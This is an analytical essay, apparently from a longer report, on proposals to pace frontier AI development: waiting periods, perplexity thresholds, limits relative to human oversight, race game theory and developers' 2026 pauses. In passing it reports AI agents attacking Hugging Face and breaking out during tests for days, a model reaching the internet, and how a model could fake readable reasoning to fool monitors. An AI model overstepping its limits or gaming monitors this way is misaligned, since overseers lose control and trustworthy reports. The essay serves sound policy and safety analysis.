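Amodei's speed limit is an attempt at such a rule. For a fixed time after finishing a new frontier model, a developer could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

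The comparison works best if each generation of models arrives faster than the last. Suppose that the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations then take

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 × (1 − 1/2¹⁰) ≈ 12 months

The tenth model takes less than nine hours to develop, so nobody could test one model before the next was finished. Pausing development for three months after each of the first nine models would add 27 months, raising the total to about 39 months.

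| Wait after each model | Second model ready | Fifth model ready | Tenth model ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 9 | Month 11.6 | Month 12 |
| 14 days | Month 9.5 | Month 13.5 | Month 16 |
| 60 days | Month 11 | Month 19.6 | Month 30 |
| 90 days | Month 12 | Month 23.6 | Month 39 |

A 90-day wait would thus provide more than the extra year or two Amodei wants. It would also give testers much more time with each model than the three days Apollo Research had with Astra before its release.

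#### Why the real delay might be shorter

These totals are for a wait in which all work on the next model stops. Amodei's proposal is milder because it keeps only the new model out of that work, while people and older models could continue.

This makes a large difference. Suppose that each new model doubles the speed of research. During the first three-month wait, the developer could do half the work on the second model at the old speed. It could then use the first model to finish the other half in six weeks, so the second model would be ready after four and a half months instead of six. Later, the developer would finish several models while an earlier one was still waiting. The tenth would be ready after about 19 months, only seven months later than with no rule.

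Anthropic already develops models quickly enough for a 90-day rule to matter. METR's report covers three unreleased models. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. Under the rule, Anthropic could not have used the July model for research on its successors until October. By then it had finished the second model and had finished, or was about to finish, the third.

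Lawmakers could close this gap by forbidding a developer to start training the next frontier model until the wait for the last one was over. That would create a series of short pauses. If self-improvement turned out to be weak, these pauses would delay development more than Amodei's version, which would add about six weeks in the earlier example where the next model took seven and a half months.

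A waiting period also limits only how often a more capable model can join the research, not how much more capable each one is. A developer could respond by making fewer, larger advances, or by making many small ones and claiming that none of them moved the frontier.

It is also hard to decide which research has to wait. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own 14-day rule, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. A tool that finds errors in training data could count as either capability or safety research. But without the exemption, developers could not use their best models for the safety work that the delay is meant to help.

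Despite these problems, a wait is much easier to verify than a direct limit on the rate of progress, because anyone with access to the records can count the days. METR needed 11 weeks inside a single company to estimate the company's speed-up, and the confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. With measurements this slow and imprecise, a law that capped progress at twice the historical rate would be very hard to enforce.

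### Capability thresholds and perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes to make further AI progress depend on safety research. A waiting period, by contrast, would end on a fixed date, whatever anyone had learned by then.

He led up to this in September with an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He worried that nobody was ready for what a "continued rapid rise in machine intelligence" would bring, MyJoyOnline reports. According to Outlook Business, he argued that AI laboratories could not deal with the risks alone and called for common safety standards and closer cooperation with governments.

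On 22 November he published a more specific plan in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree not to exceed a set level of model intelligence until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he warned that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that progress might then outpace monitoring and safety work.

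#### What perplexity measures

Pachocki wants to measure intelligence by how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage that it has not seen in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the average loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

and the perplexity is eᴸ. *L* itself is the log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

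Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its loss is about 1.03 and its perplexity about 2.8, as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. The typical probability, measured by the geometric mean, is 1/2.8, or about 0.36. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.5 because a low probability on a correct token raises the loss sharply.

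OpenAI published its own scores, measured on parts of its internal code that it keeps out of training. The figures below are from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), except for the last column, which adds the typical probability per token.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
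| "Transformative" abilities in hacking and mathematics appear | Below 0.8 | Above 0.45 |
| A model begins to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.51 |

The probabilities assume natural logarithms, the usual convention in machine learning. With base-2 logarithms, 0.91 would correspond to a probability of about 0.53, and 0.70 to about 0.62.

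These small differences add up over a long text. A fall in the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 makes the correct continuation of a 100-token passage about 400 times as likely, since e⁶ is about 403.

This kind of threshold has two advantages. Developers can follow the loss during pre-training, long before a model works as an agent, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, also notes that the loss does not depend on whether people or AI systems did the research. A developer therefore could not get around the limit by relabelling its research, as it might with a waiting period.

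#### Pachocki's four caveats

Pachocki lists four problems with his measure, and each of them would give a developer room to dispute a limit.

**Scores are hard to compare across developers.** Each firm uses its own test text and training data, and OpenAI cannot give its private code to a rival. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models have the same total loss of 700 on a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 500, their scores are 0.70 and 1.40 per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. An independent body could address the other differences by testing every model on the same secret set of texts.

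**Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about.** Pachocki defends it as a sign that new capabilities are on the way. But the evidence in the table is a few points from one company, and it doesn't show why hacking ability appeared at one score and not another. OpenAI extrapolated from those points to form its expectation for 0.68 to 0.70.

**A perplexity limit misses what happens after pre-training.** Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still produce a far more dangerous model through reinforcement learning. Perplexity would therefore have to be combined with other measurements, as Pachocki proposes.

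**Nobody knows the lowest possible loss.** Some text is unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about an eighth. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so a limit that looks comfortably distant might be closer than it appears.

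According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind also objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Both are right, but the first objection matters less here because a limit on capability needs a measure that identifies powerful models, including those that are sometimes wrong.

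Perplexity would work better as an early warning than as the whole test. If a model's score fell below an agreed level, outsiders could start examining its hacking skills, autonomy and monitorability more closely. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. His figures suggest a limit just above 0.70, before the range where OpenAI expects the next transformative abilities.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

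Altman called Pachocki's post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while". Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman made a similar call for limits on how far superintelligence gets ahead of people. The limits would change over time, and developers would need safeguards in place before crossing each new threshold.

A relative limit follows from their belief that alignment alone would not keep a system under control. On that view, the danger comes from the gap between AI and people, which can shrink as well as grow. If better tools let people follow what a more capable model was doing, the limit could safely rise. A fixed perplexity score would not reflect that improvement, but a milestone attached to the score could.

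Developers would need to measure the gap, perhaps by planting errors in a model's work and counting how many of them reviewers can find with the best available tools. Suppose reviewers find 95% of the errors in the present model's work but only 70% in its successor's. The developer would then hold the successor back until better tools raised that figure to an agreed level.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on monitorability. This is a sensible place to start because many other safeguards depend on it. A developer cannot correct misbehaviour that nobody notices, and outside examiners need some way to follow what the model did. Monitorability also fell with Astra, so a threshold based on it might soon affect models that developers are already planning.

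A developer under pressure could also pass such a test by training its model to write longer, more readable reasoning that had little to do with how the model reached its answers. A good test would therefore compare the monitor's conclusions with facts the testers already know, as OpenAI does when it plants hints in questions, and include monitors that see only the model's actions.

Altman and Brockman gave no number for any threshold and named nobody to enforce the thresholds. Without a number, two developers could endorse the essay and disagree about whether either had reached the first limit. OpenAI's statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control is serious, but under the current proposal OpenAI would also judge whether it was surrendering control.

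### If safety research stalls or succeeds early

Pacing and a strict control condition can lead to the same decisions for a long time, but they lead to different ones when safety research goes much worse or much better than expected. The result then depends on which pacing device is used.

| Rule | Safety research stalls | Safety research succeeds early |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 90-day wait | The new model joins the research after 90 days | The developer still has to wait 90 days |
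| Capability threshold with a safety milestone | Progress stops at the threshold | The developer passes the threshold without delay |
| Strict control condition | Nobody may build the system | The developer may build it once it can show control |

If research stalls, a fixed wait only postpones the problem. In the example with halving development times, the tenth model would arrive in month 19 or month 39 instead of month 12, and people would know no more about controlling it. The delay might still help in other ways, such as by giving people time to repair vulnerable software.

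A threshold tied to a research milestone would hold until researchers reached the milestone, so developers who accepted it would be agreeing to stop, possibly for good. In that respect it is a control condition applied in stages, but developers would have to prove less at each stage. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring would be an achievement, but it would not prove that people could stop or correct a superintelligence. A developer could pass several such milestones and still not meet Suleyman's demand for proof that a system will remain safe.

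If developers reach a milestone early, a fixed wait would still delay useful models after the reason for the delay had gone. Someone who worries mainly about slow progress should therefore prefer a threshold, provided that the milestone is clear and achievable.

A strict condition could keep the ban in place after the danger had passed. Researchers might solve the control problem and still be unable to prove it, since tests cannot provide certainty. A waiting period avoids this problem because it does not require proof, but for the same reason it would let through a dangerous model that nobody had learned to detect.

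Amodei's proposal would allow the two approaches to be combined, because an agency could extend the wait. The law might set a minimum of 90 days and keep the new model out of capability research until outside evaluators had reported a specified result, such as a monitor that catches a given share of planted misbehaviour. If safety research stalled, the process would then stop instead of just being delayed. But the agency would need to know in advance which result ended the wait, or it would have to negotiate the standard with a developer whose finished model was idle.

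## Why one firm cannot set the pace alone

A developer could adopt a waiting period or a capability threshold on its own, but most people who want a slower pace think this would achieve little. They argue that a firm slowing down alone would lose customers, investors and researchers while its rivals kept building more capable systems, so the world would be hardly any safer.

A firm's losses from stopping may not match its effect on the frontier. A small developer that stops may ruin its business without slowing the frontier at all. If the leading developer stops, the frontier does not advance until someone catches up, so the length of its lead determines the length of the delay.

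### Who makes the claim

In June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is", as Lawfare quotes it, but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Financial Express gives the example of OpenAI, which could lose its lead if it spent another six months testing its next model while Anthropic or Google carried on at full speed.

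Rodriguez expects pausing to put a developer further behind its rivals in the future than it does now. Today, a one-month pause lets rivals gain about a month. If a rival's AI systems did all of its research, they might do several months' worth of work in that time. She also points out that OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

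#### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of the leading AI developers, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might outgrow people's ability to understand or control them. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time". But they wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

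The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, explained that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in thezvi, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, objected that it leaves open what the extra time is for. A reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. The vagueness probably brought in more signatures, but it also means the signatories have not agreed on when anyone should use the tools.

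The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories in a copy of the list saved that day. Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

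The signatories were a small minority at their companies. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count of 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers behind these percentages come from LinkedIn, are rough, and include many people who do no research. thezvi also noted that xAI, Elon Musk's company, was conspicuously missing. Its absence matters because a single fast rival could spoil a proposal to pace everyone.

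### Two payoff tables

Axios described the firms' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both cooperated than if neither did. The following numbers, invented for illustration, show what one firm gets from each combination of choices.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
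| **Firm slows** | 8 | 0 |
| **Firm races** | 10 | 3 |

If the rival slows, the firm gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing. If the rival races, the firm gets 3 by racing and nothing by slowing. Racing is better in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 3, although each would have gotten 8 if both had slowed.

Racing alone is worth 10 only if the firm can safely enjoy its victory. But a firm that races may lose control of its model and suffer the resulting catastrophe like everyone else. Suppose this danger reduces the value of racing alone to 6.

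| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm slows** | 8 | 0 |
| **Firm races** | 6 | 3 |

The best choice now depends on what the rival will do. If the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 8*p* on average and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 3*p*. Slowing is therefore better when *p* is above 0.6. With the same payoffs, two firms will both slow down if they trust each other and both race if they don't.

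More rivals make trust harder. Suppose a firm has five rivals, each with an independent 0.9 probability of slowing, and one racer is enough to spoil the slowdown. The chance that all five slow is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, just below what the firm needs. Each rival would have to be slightly more than 90% reliable. With ten rivals, each would have to be about 95% reliable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

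Sources disagree about how many rivals matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Few of those could threaten a leading developer today. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, each has only one serious rival for now, and 90% reliability would be more than enough.

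The chance that all five rivals slow is 0.59 only if they decide independently. If they all followed the same law or agreement, and it held with probability 0.9, that chance would be close to 0.9. A common rule can therefore help without making any individual firm more trustworthy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the prisoner's dilemma model. They argue that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner gets, which would turn the first table into something like the second. They also argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If the rival slows with probability 0.7 when the firm slows, but only 0.2 when the firm races, then even with the first table's numbers, slowing has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and racing has one of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. The second argument works only if the rival can see what the firm is doing and respond,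 whereas in the textbook dilemma both players choose at once and cannot influence each other.

### How a race erodes safety

In the tables, speed is a choice between two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of *n* teams can choose any level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

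A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε increases its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

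s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity are added. It rises with μ, because cutting corners gains a team little when differences in capability decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team's capability is known to all. With μ = 2, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

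| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These races are more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that finds itself weak, or just ahead of a rival, has more reason to cut corners. In the last column, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. A team that leads by 0.4 when *e* is 1 accepts a 60% risk of disaster. If *e* were 0.4 or less, the same team could take every precaution and still win.

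In the versions where teams know at least their own capability, the most capable team always wins. The same team would have won if every team had taken full precautions, so the risk they add does not change the winner. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared technology or joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge. Having more teams usually increases the risk, though it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high.

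The model is deliberately simple and assumes that the race has one prize, that each team chooses its level of safety once, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The Hugging Face incident did not fit the last assumption, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any team had won.

### When firms can watch and answer each other

Real developers can change their speed many times. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do so at any moment, while safety research advances at a constant, slower speed. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays behind the safety research. Once it gets ahead, both firms face that risk, and a disaster would end their profits for good.

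In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on how dangerous a race is on average, measured as a rate of disaster.

- **Below 0.5**, firms cannot sustain pacing. Racing increases profits by more than the danger takes away, even when both firms race.
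- **Between 0.5 and 1**, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.
- **Above 1**, permanent racing cannot last. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never does.

If the danger is 0.9 and a firm has a small lead, its expected profit from racing is 0.345 on the paper's scale. If it slows until its rival draws level, it gets 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and 0.370 if the rival then slows down too. On these numbers, slowing is worth trying if the chance that the rival will slow down too is more than about 17%. This threshold is far below the 60% in the payoff table because the firm risks only its small lead and can start racing again once the rival has caught up. A slowdown that a firm can reverse is therefore much less risky than the usual comparison suggests,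 although these profits are illustrative and nobody has measured the real ones.

The leading firm may still refuse to slow down if the frontier is already far ahead of safety research. Waiting for the research to catch up would take too long, and existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, since firms don't have to slow down as much for it to keep up.

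Secrecy makes pacing harder. With a constant danger of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. A firm that secretly races gets about 0.34 if its rival notices immediately and starts racing too, but almost 0.42 if the rival takes a very long time to notice. Developers keep their best models internal for months, so they have good reason to doubt each other's restraint.

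This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge adds to the danger. But their teams choose only once and can use what they know only to cut corners more precisely. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when they catch each other racing, and the threat of a response deters them from doing it. Publishing how capable each firm's models are therefore becomes useful once firms have an understanding with each other to enforce, but might make things worse without one.

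### Whether a careful firm should stay at the frontier

A firm that can't slow its rivals by stopping may do more good by staying near the front. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy along these lines. Anthropic tries to show that a careful firm can succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

This is a better argument than saying that someone else will build the technology anyway because, if it is right, the careful firm changes what its rivals do. There is some evidence for it. Alberto reports that soon after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, Altman announced that OpenAI would also let independent evaluators in. Altman would probably have paid less attention to a company without a frontier model. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a firm than delaying a model, so this does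 not show that rivals would also slow down if Anthropic did.

#### Every firm can say the same

A developer can always find a less careful rival, real or imagined, and conclude that it has to keep up. If every developer does this, together they create the race that each claims to be making safer. In the version of *Racing to the Precipice* where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding a fifth team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 60% when μ = 2 and *e* = 1. A fifth team that insisted on full safety would be less dangerous but also less likely to win.

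The argument may still be true of one firm. That firm would need to show that its presence improves its rivals' behaviour by more than the added competition worsens it, and its own belief that it is careful is poor evidence of this. Outside examiners could compare the firms' practices, but measuring how each firm affects the others' behaviour would be much harder.

#### A leader can spend part of its lead

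A firm can give up some of its lead and stay at the frontier. With a six-month lead, it could test its next model for three extra months and still be first. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a leader that takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

But a lead loses value when rivals speed up. If AI research systems let rivals work three times as fast, they would make six months of progress at today's pace in two months. A leader that intends to use its lead for safety may therefore have to do so early, before it is sure that the danger justifies it. thezvi doubts that developers will often be willing to use up a lead entirely. The argument for staying at the frontier would be easier to believe if developers said in advance how much of their lead they would give up, and for what.

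#### A visible pause can change what rivals expect

In the second payoff table, a firm that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of slowing should race, because racing is worth 4.5 and slowing is worth 4. If a public pause raised that chance to 70%, slowing would be worth 5.6 and racing 5.1. A firm that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed overlooks the possibility that its own pause could make them more likely to slow.

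The pause could also fail to persuade anyone. Rivals might see it as a chance to win customers, or suspect that the firm needed the time for its own reasons. If it ended without visible progress, they might conclude that pausing is useless. The firm would make a better case by naming the danger, letting outsiders check that work had stopped, and saying in advance what would allow it to resume.

#### Being replaceable is not an excuse

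Suppose a chemical company dumps solvent in a river because a competitor would otherwise win the contract and do the same. The river is no dirtier than if the company had refused. Most people would still hold the company responsible for the dumping, though they might accept that refusing would have achieved little.

Frontier developers are also less replaceable than the solvent company. If a rival would need six months to build an equivalent model, a firm that declines to build it has delayed the danger by six months. A firm that defends its place at the frontier by saying that its presence makes an important difference cannot also claim to be wholly replaceable. It could consistently claim that others would do its capability work but not its safety work. That would be a reason to put most of its effort into safety and to avoid pushing the frontier forward, which is hard to do while selling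 the best model on the market.

### Calls for a slowdown that may be meant to fail

The belief that nobody can slow down alone also lets a firm call for restraint while giving up little. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel accused him of something like this. The title of his post, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), implies that Amodei knew the slowdown would fail. A chief executive who knew that would get credit for caution and could keep racing while blaming everyone else.

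Goertzel thinks people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives, and that Amodei's sincere worry is "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest", so he does not accuse Amodei of simply lying. This makes the charge more plausible but harder to test, since no statement by Amodei could refute it.

His actions are better evidence. Anthropic committed to one of the three steps in his plan, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The steps that would limit the pace of the whole industry depend on other firms and governments. Critics can fairly point out that Anthropic did the easier part alone. But in November it also adopted its own 14-day wait, a small but real limit on its speed.

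A conditional offer is not a sign of bad faith either, because in the second payoff table a sincere firm that doubts its rival should say "we will slow if you do." An insincere firm would say the same, and no one can tell the two apart until the rival accepts. Amodei's offer would therefore be more convincing if he stated how much Anthropic would slow down and which commitments from which rivals would be enough. Otherwise he could always say that the conditions had not been met.

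Alberto concluded from the first reactions of the US and Chinese governments that the slowdown would not happen. He may be right, but that would not necessarily mean the proposal was designed to fail. Someone who expected governments to refuse a slowdown might still propose one to prepare people for a later attempt.

### Why weakness is not permission

Even if a firm cannot slow its rivals by acting alone, it does not follow that the firm may itself build something it cannot control. To reach that conclusion, a developer needs a further premise, such as that building the system itself makes the world safer than leaving it to a rival.

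That premise requires more than the careful firm's system being safer than a rival's. Suppose the rival's system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful firm's has a 20% chance. If only one of them will be built, the careful firm reduces the risk by ten percentage points by building its own. But if both are built and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, so the careful firm has raised the total risk from 30% to 44%.

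To justify going ahead, a firm would have to expect to finish before its rival and then prevent the rival from building a dangerous system, or at least make that system much safer. It would also need to compare the risks from its own system and the rival's far more precisely than existing tests allow. A firm that does not control its own system also has little basis for promising what it will do about a competitor's.

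A developer also has options other than racing or closing down. It can keep selling the models it controls, do safety research and campaign for a common rule while declining to build a system it cannot control. A firm cannot set the industry's pace without cooperation, but it can apply the control condition to itself. In November, Amodei and OpenAI both accepted in principle that their firms might have to stop. A firm that stopped might lose its lead, and a rival might build the system anyway.

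## What happened when firms slowed down alone

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some of their work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Two had earlier loosened their written safety rules, Anthropic by withdrawing a promise to pause and OpenAI by reserving the right to relax its requirements if a competitor took fewer precautions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It modelled the policy's graded safety levels on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build a model before it could meet the requirements for that model's level.

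This promise did not depend on what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency. Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its required safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small.

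Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it committed to publishing its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It added that the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also pointed out that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

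The point about tests is true, but it does not support dropping the promise, because a developer that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous could wait for better tests. The argument about rivals is more serious, though Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023.

How often the remaining duty to pause applies now depends largely on what counts as a significant lead. Freedom Bunker reports that in November 2026 Amodei described the US frontier developers as rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead of a few months doesn't count as significant, the duty will almost never apply.

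Supporters of such policies had hoped they would restrain the companies that adopted them and test practices that a law could later require of everyone. Testing practices does not require unbreakable promises, since lawmakers can copy what several firms already do. Anthropic's risk reports can still serve that purpose. Critics of voluntary policies reply that collecting information does not stop a company from training and selling more powerful models, which is what it most wants to do. The revision is a good example, because Anthropic kept the reporting but gave up the part that could have forced it to stop.

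### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Before making the adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks in the world had really changed and conclude that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

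The reasoning works for some kinds of misuse but not for loss of control. If criminals can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent less harm. But a rival's badly contained model does not make OpenAI's own model any less likely to escape, so a second badly contained model adds a second danger.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective, while letting through 40 times as many dangerous requests as before. The condition about overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met.

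In 2026 OpenAI tightened its requirements. After Anthropic withdrew its promise, it held back more work than its new policy seemed to require. A firm's written commitment is therefore a poor guide to what it will do, since it may do more or less than it promised.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In every case below, the firm itself decided both when to stop and when it could resume.

| Decided by | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What allowed a restart |
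|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Danger of the Mythos model | Public release | About four months | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Anthropic, July and August | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Unclear |
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face incident; Astra's possible hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, attack tests and wider monitoring |
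| OpenAI, August | The same two | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to check behaviour and safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's access to the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Attack tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown |
| OpenAI, September | Bad results in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
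| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | Risk of recursive self-improvement | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model | The date |
| Anthropic, November | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Better detection |

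Most of these firms stopped because something had already gone wrong. OpenAI's response to Astra's hacking ability and Anthropic's November measures were more preventive. Only the 14-day wait has a fixed end date. The length of the other pauses depended on how soon each firm was satisfied with its own safeguards.

#### OpenAI in August

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its then-unreleased model Astra and was pausing some work on it (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI attributed a wider slowdown to this finding and the Hugging Face incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

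*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, besides pausing a major training run, OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting.

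OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring. Classifiers now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A suspicious run should therefore last at most about an hour after detection, whereas in July the agents had kept going for days.

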